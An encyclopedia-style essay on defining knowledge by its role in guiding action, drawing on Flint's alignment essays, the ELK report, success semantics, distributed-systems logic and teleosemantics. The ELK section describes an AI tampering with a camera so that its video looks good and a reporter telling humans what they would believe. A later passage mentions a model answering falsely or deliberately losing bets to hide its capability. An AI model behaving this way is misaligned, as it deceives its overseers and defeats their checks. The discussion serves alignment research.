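# Defining knowledge by its role in steering action toward goals

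## What it means to define knowledge by action

An action-based definition of knowledge identifies what a physical system knows by what its internal states do. On this approach, a squirrel knows where it buried a nut if something in its brain steers it to the right spot and its digging succeeds because the nut is there. An older philosophical tradition treats knowledge as true belief that a person has good reason to hold. Action-based definitions start instead with a physical system, such as an animal or a machine, which may contain nothing we would ordinarily call a belief. Versions of the idea appear in the philosophy of mind, control theory, biology and, more recently, AI safety research.

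In *The accumulation of knowledge*, a series of essays on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), Alex Flint (2021) asked how an observer could test the claim that knowledge is accumulating in a particular region of a closed physical system. The system might be a shipping container in which animals, plants and computers move about, or a snapshot of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, where no label marks any cell as part of a mind or a memory. In the opening essay, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, Flint (2021) required an answer to give necessary and sufficient conditions at the level of physics, so words like "agent" and "computer" could be used only after they had been defined physically. Flint wanted an account of what the claim means, not a practical detector.

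*Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), a later essay in the series, tries out the idea that knowledge is whatever produces effective action toward a goal, and proposes to test for it by moving a system into a different environment. Flint remarks there that this had been the informal standard behind all the earlier attempts. Flint turned to this definition because more obvious ones fail. Resemblance fails because a map in computer memory looks nothing like a coastline. Shared information, or "mutual information", fails because almost everything has it, even a rock in orbit, where light bouncing off the Earth leaves microscopic traces. By that definition, a camera that records everything would also know more than a person who forgets the images but understands what happened. Turning recordings into a usable model adds no new information about the world, yet knowledge seems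 to appear at that step.

### The working definition

A robot vacuum cleaner can illustrate the main terms. The system is the part of the world being studied, in this case the vacuum, and the environment is everything else that affects it, such as the rooms, furniture and people. A state is a condition that the system, or some part of it, can be in at a given moment, such as the charge in the battery or the contents of the memory. An action is something the system does that affects the environment or its own place in it, such as turning its wheels. A goal is the set of outcomes that count as success, whoever or whatever sets them. For the vacuum, the goal is a clean floor and an intact machine. A policy is the rule that determines which action the system takes for each history of inputs, and for each goal if it can pursue several.

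The action-guidance definition then counts a state as knowledge of a fact if it meets three conditions:

1. Dependence: the system's actions depend on the state.
2. Success: those actions reach the system's goals.
3. Explanation: they reach them because the fact holds.

Suppose the vacuum's stored floor plan marks one square as a drop, and there is a staircase at that spot. The vacuum turns at the edge because of the mark; it would have rolled on if the square had been blank. The vacuum finishes cleaning undamaged. The staircase is part of the reason the turn succeeds, because if that square had been ordinary floor, the same turn would have left it dirty.

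A little notation makes the conditions easier to hold apart. Let m be the state, m′ another state the system could have been in, and π(m) the action that the policy gives in state m, other inputs being equal. Let w be the world as it is, o(a, w) the outcome of action a in that world, and G the set of outcomes that make up the goal. Then:

- Dependence: π(m) ≠ π(m′) for at least one m′.
- Success: o(π(m), w) is in G.
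- Explanation, on its simplest reading: o(π(m), w′) is not in G, where w′ is a world like w except that the fact is false.

That reading of "because" covers only what would have happened to the action if the fact had been different. It leaves out how the system came to be in state m, which many people would want to include.

Each condition can fail while the others hold or seem to hold. If the vacuum stores videos but never uses them, its actions do not depend on them. A correct mark on the floor plan may steer it away from the stairs and into a corner where it gets stuck. Or the owner may sweep the whole floor while the vacuum circles the landing, in which case the staircase does not explain why the floor is clean.

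A reader's comment on *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* restates dependence in terms from economics. A medieval smith would like to treat iron differently according to its composition. The smith chooses an action in advance for every way the world might be, but must choose the same action for any two worlds the smith cannot tell apart. Information is whatever loosens this constraint. A slip of paper whose symbols vary with the iron's composition, for example, lets the smith plan separately for each kind. This model concerns the plans that the paper makes available, whereas the dependence condition above concerns what the system actually does with the state.

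The word "goal" also needs a physical account if the definition is to meet Flint's terms. Flint's earlier essay, *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations into a small target set, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeated correction, which still arrives at the right number if its current estimate is overwritten halfway through. Another is a building crew that rebuilds a wall after someone takes it down overnight. The target set can stand in for the goal without any reference to what the system wants.

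This account of goals is broad enough to count a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as an optimizing system. Flint later compared a ball on a hill, the square-root program and a team building a house. He held that only the team reaches its target by accumulating knowledge, so a system can have a target without knowing anything.

### Information, content and knowledge

A state carries information about a fact if the two vary together, so that someone who saw the state could rule out some possibilities. The usual measure counts yes-or-no questions. If a lost key is equally likely to be in any of eight rooms, it takes three questions to find the room. If the rooms are split evenly between two floors, a state that shows which floor the key is on saves one question, so it carries one bit. The measure applies to a range of ways things might have been, not to a single snapshot.

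Information of this kind is common, and it cannot be false. Scuffs on the vacuum's bumper carry information about the height of the skirting boards. If a child scratches the bumper with a fork, that scratch carries no information about the skirting boards, rather than false information.

A state has content, as distinct from information, when it represents the world as being a certain way, and so can be true or false. The marked square on the floor plan represents a drop. If a dark rug triggered the sensor, the plan is wrong about the hallway, even though the mark still carries information about dark rugs. It is hard to explain why the mark means "drop" when dark rugs also cause it, and philosophers have given rival answers.

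Knowledge requires more than true content, since a mark can be true by accident. *Knowledge and the regularity theory of information* (1990) examines the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that to know something is to have a belief that rests on information. The theory offered a way around the Gettier problem, in which someone holds a true belief for good reasons but is right only by luck. Dretske's condition concerns what caused a state, whereas the action-guidance definition concerns what the state leads to. Flint's rock poses little problem for Dretske because a rock has no beliefs, but a theory that takes belief for granted cannot provide the definition in physical terms that Flint demands.

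### Why AI researchers want a definition

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, builds its problem around an imaginary building called the SmartVault. The building holds a diamond and has many sensors and actuators that can work together to stop a thief. Its owner watches through a camera but cannot operate the machinery, so an AI system does. The core of the system is a predictor that takes in the camera's video and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record next. A search procedure then checks many possible sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

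The weakness is that the video can look good even when the diamond is gone. Some sequence of actions might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond on its pedestal. Christiano and colleagues say that the predictor "knows" about the tampering in such a case, because it correctly forecast what the camera would show after a long and intricate series of actions, one of which disabled the camera. It could hardly have done that unless its computation reflected the tampering in some way.

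Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a second output, a "reporter", to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The natural way to train it is on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well in that training. One translates the predictor's own representation of events into human terms. The other works out what a person watching the video would conclude. Their answers match until someone tampers with the camera in a way people cannot spot. To call the second reporter a failure, one has to say that the model knew better than its answer. The formal statement of ELK requires that the model not give an answer it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another.

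Everything hangs on the word in quotation marks, and Christiano and colleagues say openly that they have no formal definition of it. They list seven informal signs instead, some of them about the wording of the question and the model's grasp of human language. Three come close to the action-guidance definition:

- The fact matters to how well the model does on its training objective.
- Some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact reliably, and the tracking helps to cause the model's good score.
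- On the input in question, the model's output scores much better than it would have if the fact had been otherwise.

Replacing "gets a good score" with "reaches its goal" makes the resemblance clear. But the substitution may not be fair, since the predictor only forecasts video and it is not obvious that a training score is one of its goals.

They do not treat the signs as necessary conditions, and they admit that they cannot test for them in an arbitrary system. They leave the final decision to human judgment. They defend this by saying that every approach they had examined failed in cases where nobody would seriously dispute that the model knew, so the vagueness had not yet caused a problem. This is a reasonable defence of a research method, but it is less help to someone who has a finished machine and wants to find out what knowledge it contains.

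In the discussion under the opening essay, Flint gives the example of a robot vacuum that has sophisticated knowledge of human psychology, which nobody expected it to have. Flint writes that people might want to switch such a machine off. A vacuum that had merely recorded some videos of people would be much less alarming, even if the videos held all the raw material for that knowledge, because they lack what Flint calls "action-readiness". Action-readiness is different from simplicity. A record of the moon's path, carved night by night into a piece of wood, is very simple, but a textbook of Newtonian mechanics puts its reader in a far better position to act.

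Questioning a machine is not a reliable way to find out what it knows. A system trying to deceive its overseers might answer falsely, or lose bets on purpose to appear less capable than it is. It would also have to know a good deal about its own training to fool them. Flint therefore wanted a definition that applies directly to a machine's internals, but conceded that there may not be one.

The vacuum example also poses a problem for the definition it was meant to support. Flint says in the same discussion that an unexpected model of human psychology would be a concern whether or not the vacuum acted on it. But the dependence condition, as it stands, requires that the state make a difference to action. One could require only that the state be ready to make a difference, but one would then have to specify how ready, because with enough work the stored videos could guide action too.

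A worse difficulty is that the definition refers to the system's goals, and the machines that worry Flint are those whose goals nobody is sure of. One reader doubted that knowledge independent of any goal would ever have a neat definition. Flint agreed that knowledge exists relative to a goal, but still wanted to say what separates an ordinary rock from an alien artifact inscribed with deep facts about the universe in a form that any intelligent finder could decode. If there is an objective difference between the two, it does not seem to depend on what the finder wants.

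Five test cases help to find out where the definition holds and where it breaks:

- A thermostat turns the heating on when a room gets too cold and off when it is warm enough.
- A lucky guesser, with no idea of the way, picks the left fork in the road and arrives.
- A hardwired reflex, such as a blink when something flies at the eye, links an input to a response that was in place beforehand.
- A ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline, and the map sinks with the ship before anyone uses it.
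- A pure predictor learns only to output what will come next, and never chooses an action for the sake of an outcome.

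## Beliefs defined by the success of actions

The action-guidance definition is close to an idea that is almost a century old. In his half of Ramsey and Moore's *Facts and Propositions* (1927), Frank Ramsey asks what it is to believe something. One of his examples is a chicken that refuses to eat a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. We might say that the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous. Ramsey suggested that this need only mean that the chicken's behavior is useful if, and only if, the caterpillars really are poisonous. Avoiding them protects the chicken from harm if they are poisonous, but makes it miss a meal for nothing if they are not.

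In the notation used earlier for the robot vacuum, behaviour *a* amounts to a belief that *p* when the outcome o(a, w) is in G in exactly those worlds *w* where *p* is true. Ramsey's version thus identifies the belief's content with the behaviour's success condition, meaning whatever must be true for the behaviour to reach its goal. It covers every world, whereas the explanation condition compared the actual world with one world in which the fact was false.

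Ramsey's chicken example was a suggestion about what makes a state a belief about one thing rather than another. He thought this was the hard question, and that truth itself needed little explanation, since to call it true that Caesar was murdered is just to say that Caesar was murdered. He warned that an exact analysis of the chicken's kind of belief would be very difficult, and he set it aside to discuss beliefs that people express in words. Even for these, he ended by tying the meaning of a sentence to the actions that asserting it would lead to, and wrote, "Of this I feel certain, but of nothing more definite."

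### From the chicken to any belief

J. T. Whyte extended the idea to all beliefs in his 1990 paper "Success Semantics", which is now the usual name for the theory. A belief causes action only in combination with a desire, so Whyte defined the belief's truth condition as whatever guarantees that, for any desire the belief might combine with, the resulting action will fulfil that desire. Nanay (2012) quotes and criticises this principle in *Success semantics*.

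Suppose an observer wants to work out what a state *m* in Anna's brain is about. On several occasions, the observer knows what Anna wants and sees what *m* leads her to do.

| What Anna wants | What *m* leads her to do | What has to be true for this to work |
|---|---|---|
| To eat a cookie | Open the cupboard and reach in | There are cookies in the cupboard, and the door opens |
| To tell a guest where the cookies are | Say "in the cupboard" | There are cookies in the cupboard, and the guest understands English |
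| To keep the dog away from the cookies | Shut the cupboard | There are cookies in the cupboard, and the dog cannot open it |

In the top row, Anna's reach succeeds only if there are cookies in the cupboard and the door opens, so we can't tell from that row alone whether *m* is about the cookies or the door. The other rows have different extra requirements. Only the cookies are required in all three, so *m* is the belief that there are cookies in the cupboard.

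*Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated* (Dokic and Engel, 2004) defends the principle and clears up some misreadings of it. The truth condition is the condition in the world that stays the same across desires, whereas the result of the action changes with the desire. The relevant actions include those Anna would take if she wanted other things, as well as those she does take. The principle covers only full beliefs. If someone is half sure of rain and cancels a picnic, no state of the weather corresponds to being half sure. Dokic and Engel reply that a degree of belief must already have a content, and that this content depends on what the person would do if certain.

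The table helps itself to Anna's desires, and critics have charged that nobody could identify those without knowing her beliefs first.

### Where truth and success come apart

Anna's actions depend on more than one belief. She could be right about the cookies and still walk to the wrong room because she is confused about where the kitchen is. Nanay quotes the philosopher Simon Blackburn's remark that a person who grasps a fact correctly may still have "an indefinite amount of rubbish in her head". The usual reply treats this like a set of simultaneous equations. The belief about the cookies combines with one group of beliefs when Anna wants to eat and with another when she wants to help a guest. Each action sets a condition on a whole group, and comparing enough groups isolates what each belief contributes.

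False beliefs can also lead to success. *Still Unsuccessful* (González de Prado Salas, 2018) describes a traveller who believes that the four o'clock train leaves at five, but catches it because his watch is an hour fast. Defenders of this definition reply that a false belief can lead to some successful actions, but a belief must be true for every action it could lead to to succeed. If the traveller told a friend with an accurate watch to come at five, the friend would miss the train. A soldier's false belief that he will not be hurt may make him fight better, but it will mislead him when he decides whether to wear a helmet.

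True beliefs that lead to failure have proved much harder to deal with. Anna may be right about the cookies, the cupboard and the kitchen, but still fail because someone has locked the cupboard. The philosopher Robert Brandom pointed out that ignorance can cause failure as much as error can. John Perry observed that reaching for a glass of water works only if gravity is roughly normal, and few people who reach for a glass have a belief about that.

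Whyte's answer was that everyone who acts also believes that nothing stands in the way. If the door is locked, that belief is false, so the principle still holds. Nanay argues that this answer fails on either reading of the extra belief. It might be a belief that people need in order to be motivated to act. But people need only lack the belief that there is an obstacle, not believe that there is none, and they often try things that they think may fail. Or it might be whatever belief would guarantee success when added to the rest, which makes the principle true by definition and therefore uninformative. González de Prado Salas thinks it goes too far to call the principle uninformative, because comparing different actions could still reveal what the ordinary beliefs are about.

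Dokic and Engel instead distinguish explicit from implicit knowledge. Someone who lifts a glass does not first check that nobody has glued it to the table. But lifting it puts the person in a position to know that it was not glued down, which Dokic and Engel count as implicit knowledge. People therefore don't have to think through an endless list of obstacles. González de Prado Salas replies that only a successful action gives this knowledge. The principle requires a false belief to explain why an action failed, but a person whose hand slips off a glued glass is in no position to conclude that the glass was loose.

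He also doubts that comparing actions will ever remove every obstacle from the content of a belief. Suppose a cook believes that the water in a pot is boiling. Cooking pasta in it might fail because the pasta is rotten, so one considers another action, such as using the water to calibrate a thermometer at 100°C. Rotten pasta does not affect that, though a lot of salt in the water would. Very low air pressure would spoil both actions. One can add a third action that low pressure does not affect, but some other obstacle may affect all three, and an animal or a small child may have only a few actions to compare.

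Ruling out lucky successes requires a stricter definition, while allowing for unforeseen obstacles requires a looser one. For each desire that *m* could combine with, take the set of worlds in which the resulting action succeeds. Suppose first that *m* is true only in worlds that belong to all of these sets. One lucky action is then not enough to make the traveller's belief true, but Anna's belief about cookies becomes partly a belief about door locks and the dog. Suppose instead that *m* is true in any world that belongs to at least one of the sets. The locks then no longer matter, because Anna can still tell a guest where the cookies are when the door is locked. But a single stroke of luck is now enough to make the belief true, and an obstacle that blocks every action makes it false. Neither condition matches the content we would ordinarily give *m*.

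Some philosophers have therefore weakened the link. Blackburn gave up the claim that truth guarantees success and proposed that a part of a belief refers to a thing if, when actions based on it succeed, they typically do so at least partly because of something about that thing. A locked cupboard is then no counterexample, since there is no success to explain. González de Prado Salas objects that every success also depends on the absence of obstacles, and that our interests affect which conditions we mention in an explanation. Someone studying flight might cite the state of the air to explain why a bird caught an insect, but the bird represents the insect, not the air.

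Nanay applies the definition only to mental states that immediately guide an action, and requires only that the action be more likely to succeed if the state is correct, regardless of the person's other mental states. Reaching for an apple, for example, requires some representation of where it is, how big it is and how much it weighs. Nanay argues that these states are not beliefs. People who throw a basketball while wearing goggles that shift everything to the left miss at first, then learn to score. When they take the goggles off, they miss again and have to readjust. They see the basket and hold the same beliefs about it the whole time they are readjusting, so the state that changes is not a belief.

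This account is much closer to Ramsey's chicken example, and the exploding apple that Nanay offers as a case of bad luck does not refute it. But it leaves most human beliefs unexplained. It also still depends on the environment. If someone rigs an apple to explode only when a hand closes on it accurately, representing the apple correctly makes eating it less likely.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith raised a different objection. We want to say that Anna found the cookies because her belief was true, but if a true belief is by definition one that leads to success, this seems to explain nothing. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* defends theories like Ramsey's and Blackburn's against this objection, arguing that descriptions of content can still make good explanations of success available. The action-guidance definition is less vulnerable because its third condition refers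 to the fact itself. Anna got a cookie because there were cookies in the cupboard, which is an ordinary explanation whatever one thinks about content.

### What knowledge adds

Even if all of this worked, we would know only what Anna believes, and a belief can be true by luck. In a short 1929 note called "Knowledge", Ramsey required that, for knowledge, a belief be true, certain and produced by a reliable process. Certainty concerns how strongly the person holds the belief. Reliability separates Anna from a lucky guesser, because a reliable process would not have left her with the same belief if the cupboard had been empty.

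Dokic and Engel link this to action through their own stronger principle. They argue that someone who is intentionally doing something knows, at least implicitly, that nothing is preventing it. The beliefs behind the action must be well founded as well as true. They compare this with perception, where someone who knows by looking out of the window that it is raining is thereby in a position to know that the rain is not a film on a screen.

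Philosophers disagree about which possibilities a reliable process has to rule out, such as whether Anna, who saw the cookies an hour ago, must also be able to rule out a thief. Many say that it depends on the context.

### The knowledge of preconditions principle

A version of that question in computer science has an exact answer. Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, studies distributed systems, in which several computers work together and each has only part of the information. An agent is any component that acts, such as a computer or a cash machine. Its local state is the information it can use to decide what to do, such as the contents of its memory. A run is one complete history of the whole system, and a point is a moment in a run. The system R is the set of all possible runs.

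An agent knows a fact at a given point if the fact holds at every point in R where the agent's local state is the same. In symbols, with *s* for the local state:

K(ψ) holds at a point x if and only if ψ is true at every point y with s(y) = s(x).

Because x is one of those points, the agent cannot know anything false. Knowing something also doesn't require the agent to believe anything or work anything out.

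The principle concerns actions that have a precondition. For example, a bank may want its cash machines to pay out only to customers with enough money in their accounts. This rule doesn't refer to the machine's knowledge, but a machine that has lost its connection to the bank has to refuse even a customer with enough money, because it cannot distinguish her from a customer without enough. Moses's theorem generalises this. If an agent's local state completely determines whether it performs some action, and ψ is true whenever the agent performs that action, at every point of every run in R, then the agent performs the action only when it knows ψ.

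The proof takes a few lines:

1. Suppose that the agent acts at some point x without knowing ψ.
2. By the definition of knowing, there is a point y in R where the agent's local state is the same as at x, and ψ is false.
3. Its local state determines whether it acts, so it also acts at y.
4. But then it acts at a point where ψ is false, which contradicts the assumption that it never does.

Moses describes four agents in a line, each of which starts with a number. Agent 1 must print the largest number and nothing else. Its own number is 75, and it receives a message that Agent 2 has 100. Suppose that 100 is the largest. If Agent 2 is only reporting its own number, Agent 1 would have received the same message and been in the same local state had Agent 3 held 150. So if Agent 1 prints 100 when that is correct, it would also print 100 when Agent 3 holds 150, which would be wrong. Agent 1 therefore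 does not yet know the answer, even though it has the right number in its memory.

If the numbers instead travel up the line from Agent 4, and each agent passes on the larger of its own number and the one it has received, then Agent 1 can conclude from a message of 100 that Agents 2, 3 and 4 all have numbers of 100 or less. If Agent 3 had 150, Agent 2 would have sent a different number. Agent 1 receives the same message from Agent 2 as before, but it could have received it in fewer situations.

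An agent can also gain knowledge from not receiving a message. In another version, each message takes one tick of a clock, all the agents start together, and each forwards a number towards Agent 1 only if it is larger than any it has already sent. If Agent 1 receives 100 at time 1, knows that no agent is more than three steps away, and has received nothing else by time 3, it knows that 100 is the largest number.

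When one agent's action depends on another's, the theorem implies that agents may need to know what others know. Suppose Bob may act only when some lasting fact ψ holds, and Alice may act only after Bob. If each remembers having acted and chooses by local state alone, Alice must know that Bob knew ψ. Moses also proves that agents who must act simultaneously need common knowledge of the precondition, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

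The proof depends almost entirely on the assumption, used at step 3, that the local state determines whether the agent acts. Moses calls such an action "conscious", though the term implies nothing about experience. Suppose that a disconnected cash machine sends its cash drawer the same command for every customer, while a guard who can see the accounts holds the drawer shut whenever the balance is too low. Cash comes out only for customers who have the money, so the precondition is always met. But the machine knows nothing about their balances, because its state is the same for rich and poor customers. The theorem does not apply, because that state does not determine whether the machine pays out. If we count the guard as part of the agent, the local state includes what the guard sees, so the assumption holds and this larger agent does know that the customer has the money. Whether the agent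 knows therefore depends on what we include in it. For a similar reason, the theorem as Moses states it does not cover asynchronous systems, where an agent's state need not determine when it gets to act, though Moses says that some variants do.

Moses's definition of knowing, unlike the action-guidance definition, does not mention goals or success. In one of his examples, a lamp's switch that is off counts as knowing that the lamp is not lit, although it does nothing with this knowledge. The theorem brings in goals as rules about when an agent may act. A lucky guesser breaks such a rule in some possible run, but a reflex may never break it.

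The definition is also far stricter than anything in Ramsey or Whyte. If R contains a single run in which the cash machine pays a customer who has no money, then the machine does not know the balance on any other occasion when it is in the same state, however many payments it gets right. An engineer can avoid this by leaving the rare failure out of R. Moses shows how much depends on that choice with the example of a message that Alice sends to Bob. If R includes runs where messages go missing, Alice does not know that hers has arrived. If every message in R arrives one step after it is sent, she does know, although nothing about Alice, Bob or the message is different. For a designed system, the specification determines which runs to include. An animal or an unfamiliar machine has no specification, so whoever chooses the runs partly decides what it knows.

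## Teleosemantics: content fixed by users and functions

Teleosemantics is a family of theories on which what a state is about depends on the functions of the systems that make it or use it. An animal has no specification to settle what those functions are, but some philosophers think its ancestors' history can settle this instead. If a signal helped a bee's ancestors to find nectar, and that is why bees still use it, we have a reason for saying what the signal is for and what it is about, even though nobody chose either.

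### What a function is

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. Teleosemantic theories usually explain the difference by history. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, which kept animals alive, whereas the noise did not help them survive. On this view, an item's function is whatever its ancestors or earlier versions did that explains why it exists.

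The philosopher Larry Wright put this into a formula in the 1970s: the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there, and X is there because it does Z. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a counterexample that Wright accepted. A man grips an electrified pole, and the current that his grip conducts stops him from letting go. Under the formula, the function of his grip is therefore to conduct electricity. Most later definitions avoid this by mentioning selection. In Karen Neander's 1991 version, an organ's function is whatever organs of that type did to help the animal's ancestors pass on their genes, and so led natural selection to favour the genes that build the organ.

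The definition has to settle which earlier items count as organs of that type, and sorting them by function would make it circular. Neander and Alex Rosenberg answer that we can trace the line of inheritance and divide it wherever selection for some effect begins or ends. A penguin's flippers descend from limbs that its ancestors flew with, but selection for flying ended long ago in that line, so flying is not the flippers' function.

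Ruth Millikan, whose theory of content is the best known in the family, stresses in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) that an item's function depends on its history, not just on what it can do now. The pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin, even when it is too damaged to secrete any. Functions therefore appeal to anyone who wants to explain how a state can be false, since a false belief may fail in a similar way to a damaged gland. On the main rival account, from Robert Cummins, a part's function is its contribution to some activity of the whole that we want to analyse. This account doesn't depend on history, but critics say it cannot properly explain malfunction. Some of its defenders reply that biology does not need the idea of malfunction.

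Several of these philosophers hold that selection through learning, as well as through evolution, can give a state its function, as when an animal keeps a habit because it brought a reward. Millikan adds that a new item can take its function from the mechanism that produced it.

### Producers, consumers and the bee dance

Millikan treats every representation as a message from a producer to a consumer, with the two fitted by evolution or learning to work together. For example, a beaver that slaps the water with its tail when it senses danger is a producer, and the beavers that dive for cover in response are consumers. The producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal, such as a frog's visual system and the muscles that shoot out its tongue.

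The content of the message is the condition under which the consumer historically did its job in the normal way. "Normal" refers to how things went on the occasions that explain why the consumer still exists, even if those occasions were not usual. Even if nine splashes in ten were false alarms, the splash would still mean danger, because diving has lasted among beavers thanks to the times when it helped them escape a real threat.

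The honeybee's dance is an example of this method. A forager that has found nectar returns to the hive and runs in a straight line on the vertical comb, waggling as she goes. The angle of her run from the vertical matches the angle between the sun and the nectar, and the longer the run, the longer the flight to the nectar. Suppose that in one hive each second of waggling corresponds to a kilometre, and that a forager waggles for 1.5 seconds at 40 degrees to the right of vertical.

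1. Find the producer and the consumer. The producer is the dancing forager. The consumers are the watching bees, or more exactly whatever in them turns a dance into a flight.
2. Find the consumer's function. Flights of this kind brought nectar to ancestral hives, which is why bees still have the mechanism, so its function is to get nectar.
3. Look at the past flights that did bring nectar, and ask how. The watchers flew in the direction and for the distance that the dance set, and there was nectar at that spot. Flights that found nothing do not count, however many there were.
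4. Write down the rule that links dances to places on those successful occasions. A dance at angle *x* lasting *t* seconds goes with nectar at angle *x* from the sun, *t* kilometres away.
5. Apply the rule to this dance. It means that there is nectar now at 40 degrees to the right of the sun, 1.5 kilometres from the hive.

The rule also covers dances that no bee has performed before. If the run turns by ten degrees, the place it represents moves by ten degrees too. Millikan requires this kind of systematic match between a set of signals and a set of situations.

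The rule also determines when a dance is false. If a beekeeper takes away the dish of sugar water that the forager found, her dance is false, even if the bees that follow it come across a clover field on the way and return with food. If the nectar is there but birds eat every bee that sets out, the dance is true even though the flight fails. Cases like the birds caused the most trouble for Whyte's principle, which requires a true belief to guarantee success. Millikan requires only that the truth of such signals explain enough past successes, so neither the birds nor the lock on Anna's cupboard is a counterexample to her account.

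Part of the problem remains in another form. Ancestral bees needed breathable air as well as nectar, but the dance does not mean that the air is breathable. Some interpreters therefore include in a signal's content only the conditions specific to it, meaning those that would not normally hold without the signal.

Frogs pose a harder version of the problem. A strike of the tongue fed an ancestral frog only if the fly carried no deadly infection and no crow was waiting nearby. Does the frog's signal then mean "uninfected food, and no crow"? According to the current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan replies that the frog's visual system could have the function of producing so specific a signal only if something reaching the eye carried information about infections and crows, and nothing does. This reply is sensible, but it depends on what the producer can detect, so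 the consumer alone no longer determines the content.

Paul Pietroski invented a creature called the kimu to show a problem with teleosemantics. Kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see something red, such as the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are fewer snorf in that direction. Pietroski finds this absurd, since a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would run into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts the conclusion. Carolyn Price defends it, arguing that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red.

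The kimu are just as much of a problem for the action-guidance definition. The state sends a kimu up the hill, it survives, and it survives because there are no snorf at the top. All three conditions hold, so by this definition the kimu knows the hilltop is safe. Most people would deny this, and the red flag is a good reason to agree with them.

### Looking at the other side of the signal

Suppose a biologist finds a group of cells in a frog's brain that fire just before its tongue shoots out. To apply Millikan's theory, the biologist would trace the signal forward to the tongue and ask when striking fed the frog's ancestors. Striking fed them when there was food in front of them, so the signal means "frog food here".

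Neander looks at what causes a sensory state. She holds that the state represents whatever the system has the function of responding to when it produces that state. The frog's cells respond to small, dark, moving things. They do not respond to nutritional value, because no frog can see it, and selection cannot favour a sensitivity that no ancestor had. So on her view the signal means "something small, dark and moving". A frog that snaps at a small, dark, moving pellet has made no mistake about what is there, but a brain-damaged frog that snaps at the experimenter's hand has made one. For similar reasons, Neander's theory implies that the kimu represent red, which is what Pietroski wanted.

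A theory of this kind has to explain why the signal is about the fly-like thing rather than the light that bounces off it, since the frog responds to both. Neander answers that selection favoured responding to the light because that was a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. Fred Dretske had worried about a related case. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them down into oxygen-free mud, where they thrive, and a bar magnet held above them will draw them up to their deaths. The bar magnet misleads the bacteria if their internal magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-free mud, but not if the function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske thought that nothing in the history of the bacteria determines which description is correct.

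Neander argues that scientists need content like "small, dark and moving" to explain how vision works, since a visual system has to detect how things look first. That may well be right, but it loosens the link between content and action. A frog's strike succeeds because the thing it hits is food, and on Neander's theory the frog has no state about food. Anyone who wants the fact that a system knows to be the fact that makes its action succeed will have to side with Millikan and accept what her theory implies about the snorf. Neander's theory is also limited to sensory states. Its appeal to causes doesn't extend to thoughts about tomorrow, since tomorrow can't cause them.

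David Papineau starts from desires, holding that a desire is for whatever effect led selection or learning to favour it. He then defines a belief's truth condition much as Whyte did. This answers the complaint that nobody could identify Anna's desires without already knowing her beliefs, because we could tell what her desires are for from their history. It does not help with locked cupboards. It also has difficulty with desires that lack a suitable history, such as the wish to bury a broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree, or the wish for sunny weather, which no wish ever brought about. Papineau could reply that such desires recombine concepts that got their content from simpler desires, but nobody has worked this out in detail. For the frog, he would look for the effect that the eye and tongue together exist to produce, and ask what condition ensures that the strike produces it. For many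 years he doubted that the states of such a simple creature had any definite content.

Nicholas Shea combines the two sides in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). He drops the requirement that a producer and a consumer stand at either end of a signal, since many parts of a brain send signals in both directions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his theory, a system that represents things usually has three features:

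- It produces some outcome robustly, meaning in response to different inputs and in different surroundings. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not qualify, but one that also closes them when the light changes just does.
- Something has stabilised that outcome. Natural selection or learning may have done so, or the outcome may have helped this particular system to survive. Deliberate design can take the place of such a history.
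- It produces the outcome by means of internal parts that stand in a useful relation to the world. They may correlate with features of it, or their relations to one another may mirror relations between things outside, as distances on a map do.

The biologist would therefore test whether the frog still catches its prey when the fly comes from another side or the light is dimmer, then find out why the behaviour has lasted, and only then ask which differences among the cells match differences in the prey and help to direct the tongue. The robot vacuum also passes these tests, because it cleans rooms of many shapes, its makers designed it to do so, and its floor plan matches the layout of the house.

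Shea's demand for robustness recalls Flint's optimizing systems, which reach the same target from many starting points. A ball in a valley does this too, but Shea's other requirements exclude it. Some critics still find the requirements too weak, and others doubt that the resulting distinction matters for explaining anything. Shea's theory determines content in much the same way as Millikan's and Papineau's, so it may also face the problem of the infected fly.

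### From true content to knowledge

A forager whose sense of direction has failed might dance at random and point to nectar by chance. Her dance would be true, but few people would say that she knew where the nectar was. To exclude such luck, both Millikan and Hilary Kornblith add a biological requirement for knowledge to the requirement of true content.

Millikan (1984), in *Naturalist Reflections on Knowledge*, takes knowledge to be, roughly, a true belief produced by processes doing what evolution shaped them to do, in the circumstances to which it fitted them. The randomly dancing bee lacks knowledge because the truth of her dance has nothing to do with how bees came to find nectar. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism* groups this account with that of Alvin Plantinga, who thinks that proper function depends on a design plan and attributes the plan to God. Millikan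 is defining a natural phenomenon scientifically, so she is not much worried if her definition clashes with our ordinary use of the word "know". But the definition is only as secure as disputed claims about what evolution shaped our thinking to do.

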